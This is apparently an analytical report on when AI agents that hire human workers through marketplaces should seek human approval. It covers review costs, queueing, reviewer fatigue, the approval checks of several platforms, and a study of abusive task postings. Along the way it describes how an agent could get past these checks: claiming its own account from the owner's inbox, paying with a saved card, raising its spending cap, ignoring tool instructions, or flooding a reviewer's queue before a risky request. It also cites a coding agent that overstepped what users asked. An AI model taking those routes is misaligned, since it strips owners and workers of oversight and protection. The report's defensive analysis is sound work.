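Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of actions are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of them, and each review costs $2 in her time and $3 in delay. For the whole $350 batch, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.6 × $350 = $10.50, which is more than the $5 cost. For a single $35 visit, it is $1.05, so a review would lose the firm almost $4. Review breaks even when a wrong action would lose $5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6), or about $167.

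The batch calculation assumes that one mistake spoils all ten visits, as using last year's address list would. If each visit had its own 5% chance of going wrong, the expected saving would still be $10.50, provided the owner could check all ten as carefully in the same time. Reviewing the visits one by one would cost $50 and be expected to save the same amount. Much of the benefit of approving a plan or a batch comes from incurring *c* and *D* once instead of ten times.

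The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to $833 if the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, and is about $735 if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate Anthropic measured among software testers. A firm that wants to use the rule should therefore start by recording how often it has had to correct its agent.

The $2 for the reviewer's time is fairly generous if it covers only reading. The 80 volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds to decide when they saw a short description of the action, and 39 seconds when they saw a full log of what the agent had done. At $60 an hour, 39 seconds cost 65 cents. But even a quick decision takes up more of the owner's time than that, because she has to leave her other work and return to it.

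The cost of delay depends on the deadline. In the example, a $3 delay cost equals a rise of slightly less than one percentage point in the chance of losing the whole $350 job. Waiting from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. could easily cost more, and above $8.50 even reviewing the batch would no longer be worth the money. The owner could avoid most of this cost by having the agent send its plan before she finishes work.

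### Good offers refused, and harm that has no price

Reviewers also reject legitimate actions. In the same study, volunteers refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests, and the rate was slightly higher when the screen gave more information. Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers may have been warier than someone whose agent is usually right.

Including this cost adds (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* to the right-hand side, where *f* is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action and *G* is the cost of that refusal. With *f* at 10%, reviewing the $350 batch stops being worthwhile once a mistaken refusal costs more than about $58. Sending the agent back to correct one address costs much less than that, but making it start again on Tuesday afternoon, with a day left, could cost more. A reviewer who can edit an offer, and not just accept or reject it, will make fewer expensive refusals.

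The price of a task can also be a very poor guide to *L*. Suppose the agent tells a photographer to get a better angle from a flat roof, and this instruction has a 0.5% chance of leading to an injury costing $20,000. With the same *q* of 0.6, review saves an expected $60 on a $35 job. An amount trigger would miss this instruction, so the owner's table has separate entries for sending people indoors and onto private property.

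Most of that $20,000 might fall on the photographer, just as a worker might bear most of the harm when their identity document ends up with a stranger. A firm that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low and review too little. Other harms can't sensibly be converted into dollars. If an agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the firm shouldn't be comparing the damage with $5 of review. Actions that could cause such harm need a fixed rule, and the calculation is best kept for ordinary commercial mistakes.

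### How long people take to answer

There seem to be no published measurements of how long people take to approve an agent's hires. The nearest figures come from coding. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of their research group's everyday use of coding agents. The median gap before a person's next message was about 86 seconds, according to the data's website (SyFI, *TraceLab*). One gap in ten was longer than about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred was longer than 11 hours. Gaps of more than an hour made up about 90% of all the waiting time.

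These gaps include time people spent thinking about what to ask next, or away from a project they had finished for the day, so they are not strictly approval times. Still, they suggest that an average wait would mislead the owner, because she would usually answer within minutes and the rare overnight wait would account for most of the delay.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) uses a simple model in which the mean time to finish a case is the automatic processing time plus the product of the share of cases that go to a person and the wait for that person. Suppose an agent needs one minute per case and sends 20% of cases to a reviewer, with a nine-hour wait each time. The mean is then 109 minutes. Making the agent twice as fast would save 30 seconds, while halving the share of cases sent to a reviewer would save 54 minutes.

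### How requests pile up

Waits also grow when one person reviews for many agents. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a single reviewer can handle μ an hour. The mean time from a request's arrival to the decision is

*T* = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

A reviewer who handles 20 requests an hour needs three minutes for each. At 10 requests an hour, the mean time to a decision is 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. At 18 an hour it is 1/2 of an hour, or 30 minutes, of which 27 are spent in the queue. The reviewer is then busy 90% of the time, so a few requests close together create a backlog that she has little spare time to clear. Besanson gives the general formula for any number of reviewers, which produces these times:

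| Requests per hour | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

At 20 requests an hour, a single reviewer keeps falling further behind. A second reviewer makes a large difference at 18 requests an hour but little at 10. The firm could also cut the delay from 30 minutes to 6 without hiring anyone, by changing its triggers so that the agents send 10 requests an hour instead of 18.

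The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), and that the reviewer is always on duty. It gives a long-run average and holds only when λ is below μ. *Queue & AI* (2026) models organisations that have people check AI's work, and in its model the wait depends on how busy the reviewer is, how long a review takes and how much that time varies. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average wait in the queue would fall from 27 minutes to 13.5. To reduce variation, a firm might send quick approvals and difficult disputes to different people.

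Agents often break the first assumption. When one agent submits ten offers together, the last waits half an hour for a decision, even if no other requests arrive that day. The third assumption fails whenever the owner is asleep.

Besanson compares the wait for review with how long the firm can still undo the action cheaply. If a photographer can be replaced at little cost until noon but a reviewer won't see the request until 2 p.m., the checkpoint has failed. Either the firm adds reviewers or the software refuses the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum workload per reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it.

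### Research on when to ask

A fixed confidence threshold ignores how serious a mistake would be. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent estimate how much an answer would improve its decision, subtract the burden of the question on the user, and ask only if the result is positive. This is close to the rule above, though it applies to questions about what the user wants and not to approvals. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it relies on the model's own probabilities, so an agent that is wrongly sure of the address would still not ask.

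*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person. Each agent can search its records for a missing detail, ask the person or continue with other work. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. If the shopfront agent doesn't know whether customers may appear in the pictures, it should ask the owner immediately and search for photographers in the meantime. An agent with nothing else to do may be better off checking old orders before it asks.

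They also proved that no priority score based on each task alone always puts the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, it is better to answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

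Their method for coordinating the questions cost 18–31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking. A trial with AI agents making purchasing decisions compared their method with one that ignored the queue. When searching was expensive, their method saved 11% if the person was rarely available and nothing if the person was always available. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it doesn't account for mistakes by tired reviewers.

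Turan's simulation includes reviewer fatigue. The reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of requests, then gets steadily worse. When that number was 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through if the software sent the reviewer 64% of all actions. Even then, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything. The exact figures mean little, since Turan chose the fatigue curve and the test actions were unusually hard. But the mechanism is plausible, and it affects the rule above because each extra request takes the reviewer's time and also lowers *q* for every request after it. An attacker could exploit this by filling the queue with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one.

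### Limits and later audit instead of approval

If people approve nearly everything, a company might do better to set fixed limits, let the agent work and audit the results. Anthropic's figures are the best evidence for this view. In August 2026 it began using an automated check by default on most plans, instead of having its coding agent ask users for approval. The check blocks risky actions. In Anthropic's test with paid software testers, it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

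Requests for approval can also drive people to abandon oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Some users had done so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's researchers have argued that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without making anyone safer.

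There are good reasons not to apply these findings directly to hiring. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Its comparison of real sessions was not an experiment, and people may choose manual approval for their riskier work. The automated check runs before the command does, so its success supports automated checks in advance but is little evidence about audits afterwards. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

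Besanson objects to relying on audits because they apply a rule only after the agent has broken it. In his simulated purchasing task, checks before each action prevented every forbidden purchase. That result was guaranteed because he assumed the checks made no errors, but his point about timing doesn't depend on the simulation. If an agent wastes a photographer's afternoon, the firm can't give that time back the way a programmer can often restore a deleted file from a backup.

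Neither side defends 31 requests for one errand, and a spending limit is itself a check in advance, so the dispute is over actions that are within the limits but hard to undo, such as confirming a stranger for a $35 visit. For these, I think one approval of the plan is worth more than ten separate approvals or an audit alone. If the agent had used last year's addresses, the budget would have capped the firm's bill at $350, but only someone who read the addresses on Monday could have prevented the ten wasted trips.

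## How marketplaces check an agent's offer to a worker

A firm can build approval of the plan into its own software, but an operator who connects a ready-made agent to a marketplace may get only the checks that the marketplace provides. These checks differ widely among three marketplaces that accept agents as clients. OpenTrain hires nobody until a signed-in person agrees, RentAHuman sends most clients a payment page, and Human Pages relies mainly on instructions to the model. The companies' developer documents describe how these checks are designed but don't report how often people refuse the requests they receive.

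### OpenTrain: a person confirms every hire and payment

OpenTrain is a marketplace for people who prepare data for training AI models, for instance by drawing boxes around cars in photographs. An agent can do most of the recruiting by itself, using the 41 tools listed in OpenTrain's *MCP Tool Reference* (version of 26 July 2026). It submits a job description, and the server replies with a question for each missing detail, which the agent passes on to its operator. The agent can then publish the job, subject to OpenTrain's moderation and a daily limit. It can also rank applications as they arrive by price, AI interview score and how well each résumé matches the job. The operator doesn't have to approve any of these steps, and so may never look at the people the agent ranked low.

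An agent can open its own account on OpenTrain. Until a person claims the account, according to OpenTrain, the agent can post jobs and read applications but can't hire, message candidates or spend money. To start the claim, the agent has about 24 hours from registration to give OpenTrain its owner's email address. OpenTrain then sends the owner a verification link. Once the owner accepts, the account is theirs, they can add a payment method, and the agent's access key starts working for the claimed account.

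Claiming the account is meant to ensure that a person has accepted responsibility for it before the agent hires anyone. But the agent supplies the email address, so an agent that can read an inbox might be able to claim the account itself. A firm that lets its agent read the owner's email would do better to create the account in OpenTrain's app, where it belongs to a person from the start.

The example in OpenTrain's *Hire and Pay* (27 July 2026) is a batch of 10,000 dashcam images for $450. A hire goes through these steps:

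1. The agent asks to hire an applicant and proposes a first milestone, which is a part of the work with its own payment.
2. The server checks that a person has claimed the account, that the agent's key permits hiring, and that a card or prepaid credit is available for the cost.
3. Instead of hiring the applicant, the server stores an approval request and returns a link to it.
4. The agent passes the link to the owner, in a chat or by any other channel.
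5. The owner signs in, reads the terms, changes them if she wishes, and chooses how to pay.
6. When she confirms, OpenTrain creates the contract and puts the money for the first milestone into escrow.

The owner pays the $450 plus a 10% marketplace fee and a $9.95 fee to start the contract, for a total of $504.95. If she changed the terms, her version applies. A faulty agent can delay a hire by never delivering the link, but it cannot complete one.

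The same procedure applies when the agent asks to fund a later milestone, release a payment or end a contract that still has money in escrow. Confirmation is still needed when the account has prepaid credit, and a person also has to pay for any top-up. OpenTrain's *Human Approvals (Co-Sign)* (28 July 2026) explains that a software fault, a malicious instruction or a misread requirement could otherwise be expensive.

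This reasoning is mostly about the operator's money. If no funded milestone remains, the agent can end a contract immediately without human approval. A worker who had finished one batch of images and expected another could lose that work because of the agent's mistake.

### What the reviewer sees, and what happens to repeated requests

For a funding request, the link opens the ordinary contract page with the payment form already filled in. OpenTrain's sample screen shows the worker's name ("Marcus O."), a milestone name, a due date, a description and a button to deposit $450. A banner identifies the payment as the agent's request and includes a button to decline it. The hiring screen in OpenTrain's *Hire and manage contracts* shows the person, the hourly rate, the total deposit and the payment method. These details are enough to catch a wrong price, but the owner would have to open the other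 applications to judge whether the agent chose the right person.

The owner also relies on the agent to describe the job. When an agent requests a hire, it must fill in the milestone's amount, but the name, description and due date are optional. An owner could therefore receive a request to hire someone for $35 that doesn't include where the person is supposed to go. She should decline a request like that, or tell the agent to put the address in every description.

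On OpenTrain, an agent's request for the owner's approval expires after about 72 hours and can't take effect after that. If the agent repeats a request that is still pending, the server returns the existing one, so the owner doesn't get duplicates. If the agent asks for the same hire on different terms, the new request replaces the old one, so the owner can't accidentally approve outdated terms. If the agent tries again after the hire has gone through, the server returns an error instead of creating a second contract, as could otherwise happen after a dropped connection. OpenTrain tells developers to treat this error as success.

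A refusal is final for that request, but OpenTrain only advises the agent to talk to its owner before making another, so the agent could ask again without doing so. If the agent tries to hire an applicant whom a reviewer has marked "Not a fit", the server rejects the first attempt, but the agent can repeat it with an override. The owner still has to confirm the hire, but may be asked to approve someone the firm had already ruled out.

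A badly named notification could also mislead a developer. OpenTrain sends an event called `approval.confirmed` when a request reaches any outcome, including refusal and expiry, and the agent's software has to check a separate status field for the outcome. An agent whose software relied on the name might tell a rejected applicant to start work. No money would move, but the applicant might spend hours working without having been hired.

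### RentAHuman: the check comes with the bill

According to version 1.12.0 of RentAHuman's developer instructions, which Pkg Stats displayed on 31 May 2026, an agent can get an account in two ways. It can register with a name and an email address and receive an access key at once, without a human operator, or it can request a pairing code, which its operator enters on her account page. Pairing connects the agent to a person, but it happens once and doesn't give her a say over later offers. The agent can look up whether its account is paired and verified and what it may do, which suggests that unpaired agents face some restrictions, but the instructions don't list any for hiring.

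On a standard account, the operator gets her chance to object when the agent sends her a link to a payment page run by Stripe, a payments company. If the agent used `book_service`, which reserves a time slot for a service that a worker advertises, the booking stays pending until she pays. If it used `rent_human`, which assigns a worker in a single call, she can still refuse to pay, but the agent has already chosen someone.

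Even when payment comes first, a payment page is a poor place to review a job. It normally shows what the customer is buying and the price. She might notice a charge for ten visits instead of one, but she probably wouldn't notice an outdated address. An agent that controls a browser with a saved card might also pay the bill itself.

Enterprise accounts skip this page. On these accounts, the agent can even confirm that the work is complete, because the tool that lists its rentals also prompts it to confirm delivery and release payment. This could suit a large company with its own approval software. Enterprise clients without such software would have the fewest checks, even though enterprise clients probably hire the most people.

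RentAHuman confirms direct bookings immediately. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Bookings API*, a third-party profile from October 2026, lists one request for making these bookings and another for changing them. RentAHuman's replies to agents always include a field with the next call to make, and a simple booking can go straight from confirmed to completed. In its replies, OpenTrain instead tells the agent to show a person a link.

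RentAHuman's public pages give more weight to human review. *Hire humans for any task* (version of 3 December 2026) tells clients to check the evidence against the task before they approve it and release the money. It also invites them to let an agent choose the worker. A client who follows this advice has a good check on the finished photographs, but the developer instructions don't require a person to do the checking.

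RentAHuman's clients can set a spending alert, a spending cap and an automatic top-up, with amounts of up to $100,000, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Wallet API* (July 2026). A $413 cap would cover the ten visits and the marketplace's 18% fee, and should stop a mistaken order for 100 visits. But clients can also change these settings through the API, so a firm should find out whether its agent's key can raise the cap.

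RentAHuman may offer less protection against repeated requests than OpenTrain. In July 2026, API Evangelist gave RentAHuman zero out of nine points for idempotency, based on its public technical documents. A firm should test how RentAHuman handles a repeated booking before relying on automatic retries.

Operators can add some of the missing control on the agent's side. The documentation for Sazabi, an agent product that connects to RentAHuman, warned in September 2026 that the access key can be used to hire workers and trigger payments. It recommended leaving the connection read-only unless the operator intends the agent to act. The operator can also enable tools individually, for example by letting the agent search profiles while blocking `rent_human`.

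### Human Pages: instructions without a check for consent

Human Pages puts its main safeguard in its tool descriptions, which a model reads when choosing a tool. Drio's directory entry *Human Pages MCP server*, updated on 20 April 2026, reproduces these descriptions. The description of `create_job_offer` includes instructions to confirm the price, the task and the payment method with the user, and to "never create offers autonomously". There are similar instructions for approving finished work, recording a payment, starting a continuous payment and setting the wallet address.

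The instructions leave a large gap for hiring through the public job board, where an agent can advertise a job with `create_listing` and hire an applicant with `make_listing_offer`. The description of `make_listing_offer` defines the offer as a binding commitment to pay but doesn't tell the model to ask anyone first. A model could therefore follow every instruction and still hire ten photographers without the owner's agreement.

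The instructions about money are also inconsistent. One description allows the agent to create a cryptocurrency wallet without asking, while another requires the user's knowledge and consent. The tool for recording a cryptocurrency payment requires the number of a completed transfer, so an agent that asked for approval only when instructed to, just before recording the payment, would already have sent the money.

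Everything Human Pages has published suggests that its server doesn't check whether the user has approved an offer. Glama's *Human Pages* (May 2026) lists all 20 inputs that `create_job_offer` accepts. They include the worker, the price, the description and the agent's key, but no record of the user's approval. The server checks the key, a daily limit, and any minimum price or maximum distance that the worker has set. A June 2026 listing on Glama has shorter tool descriptions with no instruction to ask the user, so some agents may not receive even that instruction as a safeguard.

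The company's own software also hires people without asking a person to approve each offer. In April 2026 Human Pages (2026) proposed an addition to AgentQL, a tool that extracts data from web pages. When an extraction fails, the added code finds an available worker, creates a paid job and waits for the result. This code couldn't work if the server required a person's consent to each offer. A saved copy of the page shows the proposal still open. *Hire Real Humans from Automation*, Human Pages' connector for the automation platform Apify, similarly sends an offer once it has a key, a worker, a title, a description and a price. The connector was still available in November 2026.

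The daily limits constrain agents only weakly. A registered agent can make 15 direct offers and post five listings a day. If it tried to order 100 visits, it could make 15 offers before reaching the limit, which would commit the firm to $525. It could then bypass the limit for 25 cents per offer, or $21.25 in fees for the other 85. The limit also applies to the number of offers rather than their value, so it wouldn't stop a single offer of $5,000.

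Every hire involves at least one human decision, because workers can turn an offer down. But a photographer who gets an offer is deciding whether the job suits her, and she can't tell whether the firm's owner wanted it. Probably few people have faced this choice so far. Socket's *humanpages* recorded 32 weekly downloads of the software package in August 2026, although agents can also use the company's hosted server without downloading anything.

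### Other platforms

Upwork, a much larger and older freelance marketplace, has added AI to hiring but has not documented an agent that hires by itself. Its assistant, Uma, writes job posts, conducts instant interviews, summarises them and reviews proposals, according to a September 2025 record by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on living and working conditions. The record does not list making offers or paying workers among Uma's functions, so clients presumably still made those decisions.

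A client who reads only Uma's summaries may still be choosing from a shortlist that Uma largely determined. Eurofound notes that many users found Uma generic and lacking in insight, and that Upwork's own research institute concluded that such agents need strong human oversight. The record is more than a year old, and Uma may have gained other powers since.

Whop, a marketplace for digital products, requires advance permission to move funds from a company account, according to its *Create Bounty* (July 2026). One call then publishes a paid task and immediately moves the whole reward into escrow, which would be $350 for ten photographs at $35 each. A person therefore decides once, when granting the permission, and after that the account's balance is the practical limit on how much a mistake can cost.

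Human Menu, a small service that Glama listed in June 2026, gives the model no tool for registering itself, so the operator has to set up the account. The operator can also set a ceiling on automatic payments, and the software refuses any invoice above it. With a ceiling of $40, a $35 payment would go through automatically. As documented, the ceiling applies to each invoice, not to the total.

### What happens if nobody answers

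The three main marketplaces also differ in their timeout defaults, both for a new hire and for payment after the work.

| | OpenTrain | RentAHuman | Human Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirms a hire | A signed-in person | Whoever pays, on a standard account; nobody for direct bookings | The user, if the model asks |
| What the server enforces | A claimed account; a person's confirmation of each hire and payment | A valid key; payment in advance on standard accounts; the client's spending cap | A valid key; daily limits; the worker's minimum price and maximum distance |
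| If nobody answers about a hire | The request lapses after about 72 hours | `book_service` stays pending; a direct booking is already confirmed | The model should wait, but the server would accept the offer |
| If nobody answers about finished work | The request lapses after about 72 hours and the money stays in escrow | Escrow pays the worker two days after the deadline | Escrow, if used, pays after a period for disputes; other jobs normally pay in advance |

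OpenTrain handles hires and payments the same way: an agent makes a request, and the owner must approve it before it expires. In the *Approve Milestone* guide's example, an agent requests a release of payment on 12 June and the request expires on 15 June. If the owner is away and misses the deadline, the worker isn't paid until the agent asks again and the owner approves. The guide describes no automatic payment for a worker whose client stops responding.

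RentAHuman's automatic release protects the worker from an absent client. If photographs were due on Wednesday, the worker would be paid on Friday unless the owner or the agent opened a dispute. The instructions tie the release to the deadline and mention no check that the worker has delivered anything. A photographer who took no photographs might be paid if neither the owner nor the agent noticed.

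A marketplace could sensibly let an unanswered hire lapse, as OpenTrain does, and pay automatically for finished work, as RentAHuman does, provided the worker has submitted something.

A request can stay open past the job's deadline. If the agent asked OpenTrain to hire a photographer at 11 p.m. on Monday, the request would stay open until 11 p.m. on Thursday, 29 hours after the photographs were due. None of the 41 tools withdraws a pending request, so the owner would have to notice the due date herself, and could do so only if the agent had filled it in.

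### The shopfront errand on each marketplace

The number of human decisions in the errand depends heavily on the marketplace and the route the agent takes through it. The counts below assume a separate $35 job for each shopfront and leave out one-time steps such as claiming an account or adding a card. They also assume OpenTrain, which specialises in AI training data, would accept the job.

| Route | Decisions before the visits | Decisions after the visits | Total |
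|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrain | 10 hires | 10 payments | 20 |
| RentAHuman, standard account using `rent_human` | 10 payments | None required | 10 |
| RentAHuman, enterprise account | None required | None required | 0 |
| Human Pages, direct offers, model follows its instructions | 10 offers and 10 payments | 10 approvals of the work | 30 |
| Human Pages, job board, model follows its instructions | 10 payments | 10 approvals of the work | 20 |
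| Human Pages, model ignores its instructions | None | None | 0 |

Human Pages has both the highest count and the lowest, because its checks depend on the model. Its instructions also don't require a separate question for each worker. If the model put all ten offers in one message, and later sent one message for all the payments and another for all the photographs, the owner would need to answer only three times.

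OpenTrain's 20 confirmations are the most dependable, but they suit such small jobs poorly. At the earlier example's invented rates, a separate review paid for itself only if a mistake would lose the firm at least about $167. OpenTrain's own $450 example is well above that, but a $35 visit is far below it. OpenTrain's fees are also proportionally higher on small contracts. The ten visits would cost $484.50 there, at $48.45 each, compared with $413 on RentAHuman.

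None of the three marketplaces requires approval of the whole plan. If the agent used last year's addresses, it could publish the job on any of the three marketplaces without anyone reading the list. On OpenTrain, the owner would have ten later chances to notice the mistake if the agent included the addresses in its hiring requests. On a standard RentAHuman account, she would see ten payment pages, possibly after the marketplace had assigned the photographers.

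The owner would therefore still want her own software to stop the agent from posting anything until she approves the plan. With that one approval, the errand would take 21 decisions on OpenTrain and 11 on a standard RentAHuman account. If the agent got around her software, the marketplace's checks would be a second barrier. Human Pages would provide no second barrier, so her software would also have to block both `create_job_offer` and `make_listing_offer` until she agreed.

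## Checking what workers are asked to do, and who gets the work

When the owner approves a plan for the shopfront errand, she decides both that the task is fit to give to anyone and how the agent may choose the people who do it. Either decision can go wrong on its own. The agent might send an excellent photographer into a private yard, or give a proper task to someone who lives two hours away.

To judge the task, a reviewer needs the text the worker will receive, including the address, any links, the number of people wanted, and what evidence they must send back and where. ClawHub's *Rent-A-Human-Agent + Bounty Hunter*, a security scan of an add-on for using RentAHuman, recommends showing the exact title, description, price, recipient and consequences before the agent posts or books anything. The reviewer should also see the task's purpose and the agent's other recent postings. To judge the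 choice of worker, she needs the selection criteria, the runners-up, the people the agent filtered out, and how much work each chosen person already has.

Marketplaces also have their own rules about tasks. Upwork bans academic cheating and fake product reviews. It mainly hosts work that people can do on a computer, so it also turns away jobs such as building a fence, and it might turn away an honest request for ten shopfront photographs.

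### What 303 postings contained

Mehta and Deshkumar provide the most detailed evidence on what these marketplaces ask of people. On 20 February 2026, nineteen days after RentAHuman launched, they downloaded its 303 publicly visible postings, which offered 12,049 openings in total. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke postings priced at about a million dollars.

The ID attached to each posting showed how it had reached the site. People or software using the website submitted 204 postings, 52 came through the programming interface, and 47 came through MCP. Programs can post directly through the last two channels, which together supplied 99 postings, or 32.7%.

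Two researchers read every posting independently and marked whether it was relevant to security. They then discussed their disagreements and treated a posting as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They sorted the abusive postings into six classes:

| Type of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for fraudulent use | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
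| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
| Getting past a login check | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral rewards | 5 | $4 |

The median price was $25 across all postings, though the study's summary gives it as the median for this abuse. In four of the six classes, the typical price was much lower.

The researchers then wrote seven rules to screen postings for telltale phrases, contact outside the site, or many openings at low pay. The rules flagged 52 postings, 17.2% of the total. The researchers counted 51 of these as abuse and one as a false alarm. The rule about many openings at low pay flagged 35 of the 52, including the false alarm.

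### Problems with the result

The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings, then tested them on the same postings. This shows that seven simple rules can describe the abuse in that collection, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work on new postings. A fairer test would have applied them to postings from the following month.

The false-alarm count also depends on some choices that favor the rules. The study counted two postings as abuse after the rules flagged them, although one researcher had considered them borderline, and it didn't count flags on obvious tests or spam as false alarms. A bigger problem is that at least 16 of the 51 supposedly abusive postings have no class, since the class counts add up to only 35 and may include two postings twice. If only 35 were really abusive, 17 of the 52 flags would be false alarms, about one in three.

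The agreement between the researchers is probably lower than reported, too. Mehta and Deshkumar give a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they also report 24 disagreements, and with that many among 303 postings, kappa cannot exceed about 0.84. If roughly 51 postings were abusive, it would be about 0.72, which is still decent agreement.

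Their broad definition of a security problem includes a request to photograph a glacier with location data, a request to deliver a soft drink to someone in Barcelona, and calls to a public library to confirm its opening hours. Any of these could be innocent. By the same standard, a reviewer might classify the shopfront errand as reconnaissance.

A programmatic channel also doesn't prove that an autonomous agent wrote the posting. A person can use an access key, or approve each call an agent makes through MCP. Better signs of automation are that the busiest MCP account submitted 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and that some postings asked workers to send results to an address that works only on the client's own computer. Software probably produced these postings, but a person may still have chosen every task. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, from the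 same month, reported that people often seemed to be setting up or testing the jobs. An agent that controls a web browser can also be mistaken for a person using the website.

More than half of the postings date from the site's first days, so the study is weak evidence of how common abuse is now. It does show that crude, openly worded abuse stayed online, including requests for a hundred accounts with shared passwords, and that simple screening would have caught it.

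### Passing doubtful tasks to a person

Terac's *Opportunity Policy* (2026) describes automatic screening on a marketplace that serves both organisations and AI agents. Before a task goes live, an AI system reads its title, description, instructions, links, screening questions and the profile of the people wanted. It also checks the new text whenever a client edits a live task, so a client can't avoid screening by launching a harmless task and then changing it. If the check fails to run, the task doesn't launch.

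At Terac, a person reviews a task only if the client appeals a refusal, and the company aims to answer within two business days. An appeal could therefore take all the time available for the shopfront errand. A harmful task that passes the check gets no human review under this process, since its client has no reason to appeal.

It would help if the software could hold a doubtful task for a reviewer, as well as refusing tasks that clearly break a rule and publishing those that raise no concern. The approval request sent to the reviewer should contain the task's full text, the rule that caused the hold and the client's recent postings. She could then publish the task, refuse it, edit it or ask the client what it is for. For example, a request for "photographs of the entrance, including staff" might become acceptable once the client removed the mention of staff.

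Mehta and Deshkumar propose that marketplaces require human approval when a posting exceeds a limit on price or openings, or belongs to a risky category. Most of the abusive postings they found had low prices, so a price limit alone would work poorly. A limit on openings is more useful, and a category rule can catch a harmful task that needs only one worker.

The study's postings averaged about 22 a day over 14 days. One person spending three minutes on each could have reviewed them all in a little over an hour a day, or only the flagged ones in 11 minutes a day. The true workload would have been somewhat larger, because the researchers could not see postings that the site had hidden or deleted. A new marketplace could review every posting, although a large one has to be more selective.

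Upwork instead has the operator read the posting. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the terms of Upwork's MCP trial, in force from 30 June, let an agent search jobs and profiles freely but require the operator to confirm each job post, message or proposal. The operator must log in to Upwork to sign a contract or move money. When Upwork (2026) opened the service to all customers in August, it described agents that post jobs, shortlist freelancers and draft offers, and quoted a customer who said he had to confirm every change. Confirming each post gives the owner a chance to notice last year's addresses before anyone applies. But a dishonest operator would confirm a harmful posting, so the marketplace still needs its own screening.

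### Tasks that look harmless one at a time

A request to confirm a library's opening hours looks harmless whoever sent it and whatever they plan to do with the answer. If ten workers each photograph the same person's front door on a different morning, their photographs amount to surveillance, although each posting could read almost the same as a request to photograph a shop for a survey.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares this to a heist film in which each member of the team learns only their own part of the plan. When an agent hires workers separately, they may not know about each other or realise that they are contributing to a crime. The paper argues from hypothetical scenarios, so it isn't evidence that such crimes are common, but the RentAHuman data show that the individual tasks are cheap to buy.

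Some marketplace rules depend entirely on a task's purpose. Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* forbid clients to collect photos or videos for a database that identifies people. A reviewer who sees a single request for a photograph cannot tell whether it breaks this rule, but she might be able to if she saw 400 requests from the same client, all asking for faces.

Software has to assemble the groups, because 303 postings make 45,753 possible pairs. It could group tasks that share a client, an address, a named person or a destination for the results, and send a group to a reviewer when it grows unusually large or mixes sensitive requests. The reviewer should then decide on the group as a whole, because the tasks can each look fine when judged one by one.

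Neither the operator nor the marketplace has all the relevant records. The operator's log covers everything its agent posted on every marketplace, so it is the best place to catch an honest firm's agent doing something the firm didn't intend, but it doesn't help when the operator means harm. A marketplace can compare different clients' tasks on its own site, but an agent could divide a job among several sites, which would have to share information to detect it.

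### How an agent chooses among workers

An agent usually starts by removing people who don't meet fixed conditions, such as distance from the shop or a minimum rating. It then ranks the rest by price, reviews, past punctuality and fit with the task, and makes offers starting with the highest-ranked person. The marketplace may already have filtered the candidates. According to ConductAtlas, Upwork Now, a pilot that began in July 2026, may use automated matching to invite freelancers to jobs. A suitable person whom the matching overlooked might never appear in the agent's log.

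The order in which the agent fills jobs can matter as much as how it ranks workers. Suppose Ana can reach the shops on both Mill Street and Station Road but has time for only one visit, while Ben, whose reviews are slightly worse, can reach only Mill Street. If the agent fills Mill Street first, it will choose Ana and have nobody for Station Road. If it considers both shops together, it will send Ben to Mill Street and Ana to Station Road.

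*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested a related difference in 20 simulated workflows managed by OpenAI's GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced. One version of the manager assigned every task at the start by matching skill descriptions to requirements, while the other reasoned about one action at a time. In workflows with many actions, such as an airline launch, assigning everything at the start scored 0.373 higher on goal completion. The step-by-step version often stalled while later tasks waited for a person to finish an earlier one. Assigning everything early also makes human review easier because the owner can read all ten assignments on one page, though she or the agent will have to revise it when someone drops out.

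### Experiments with AI managers

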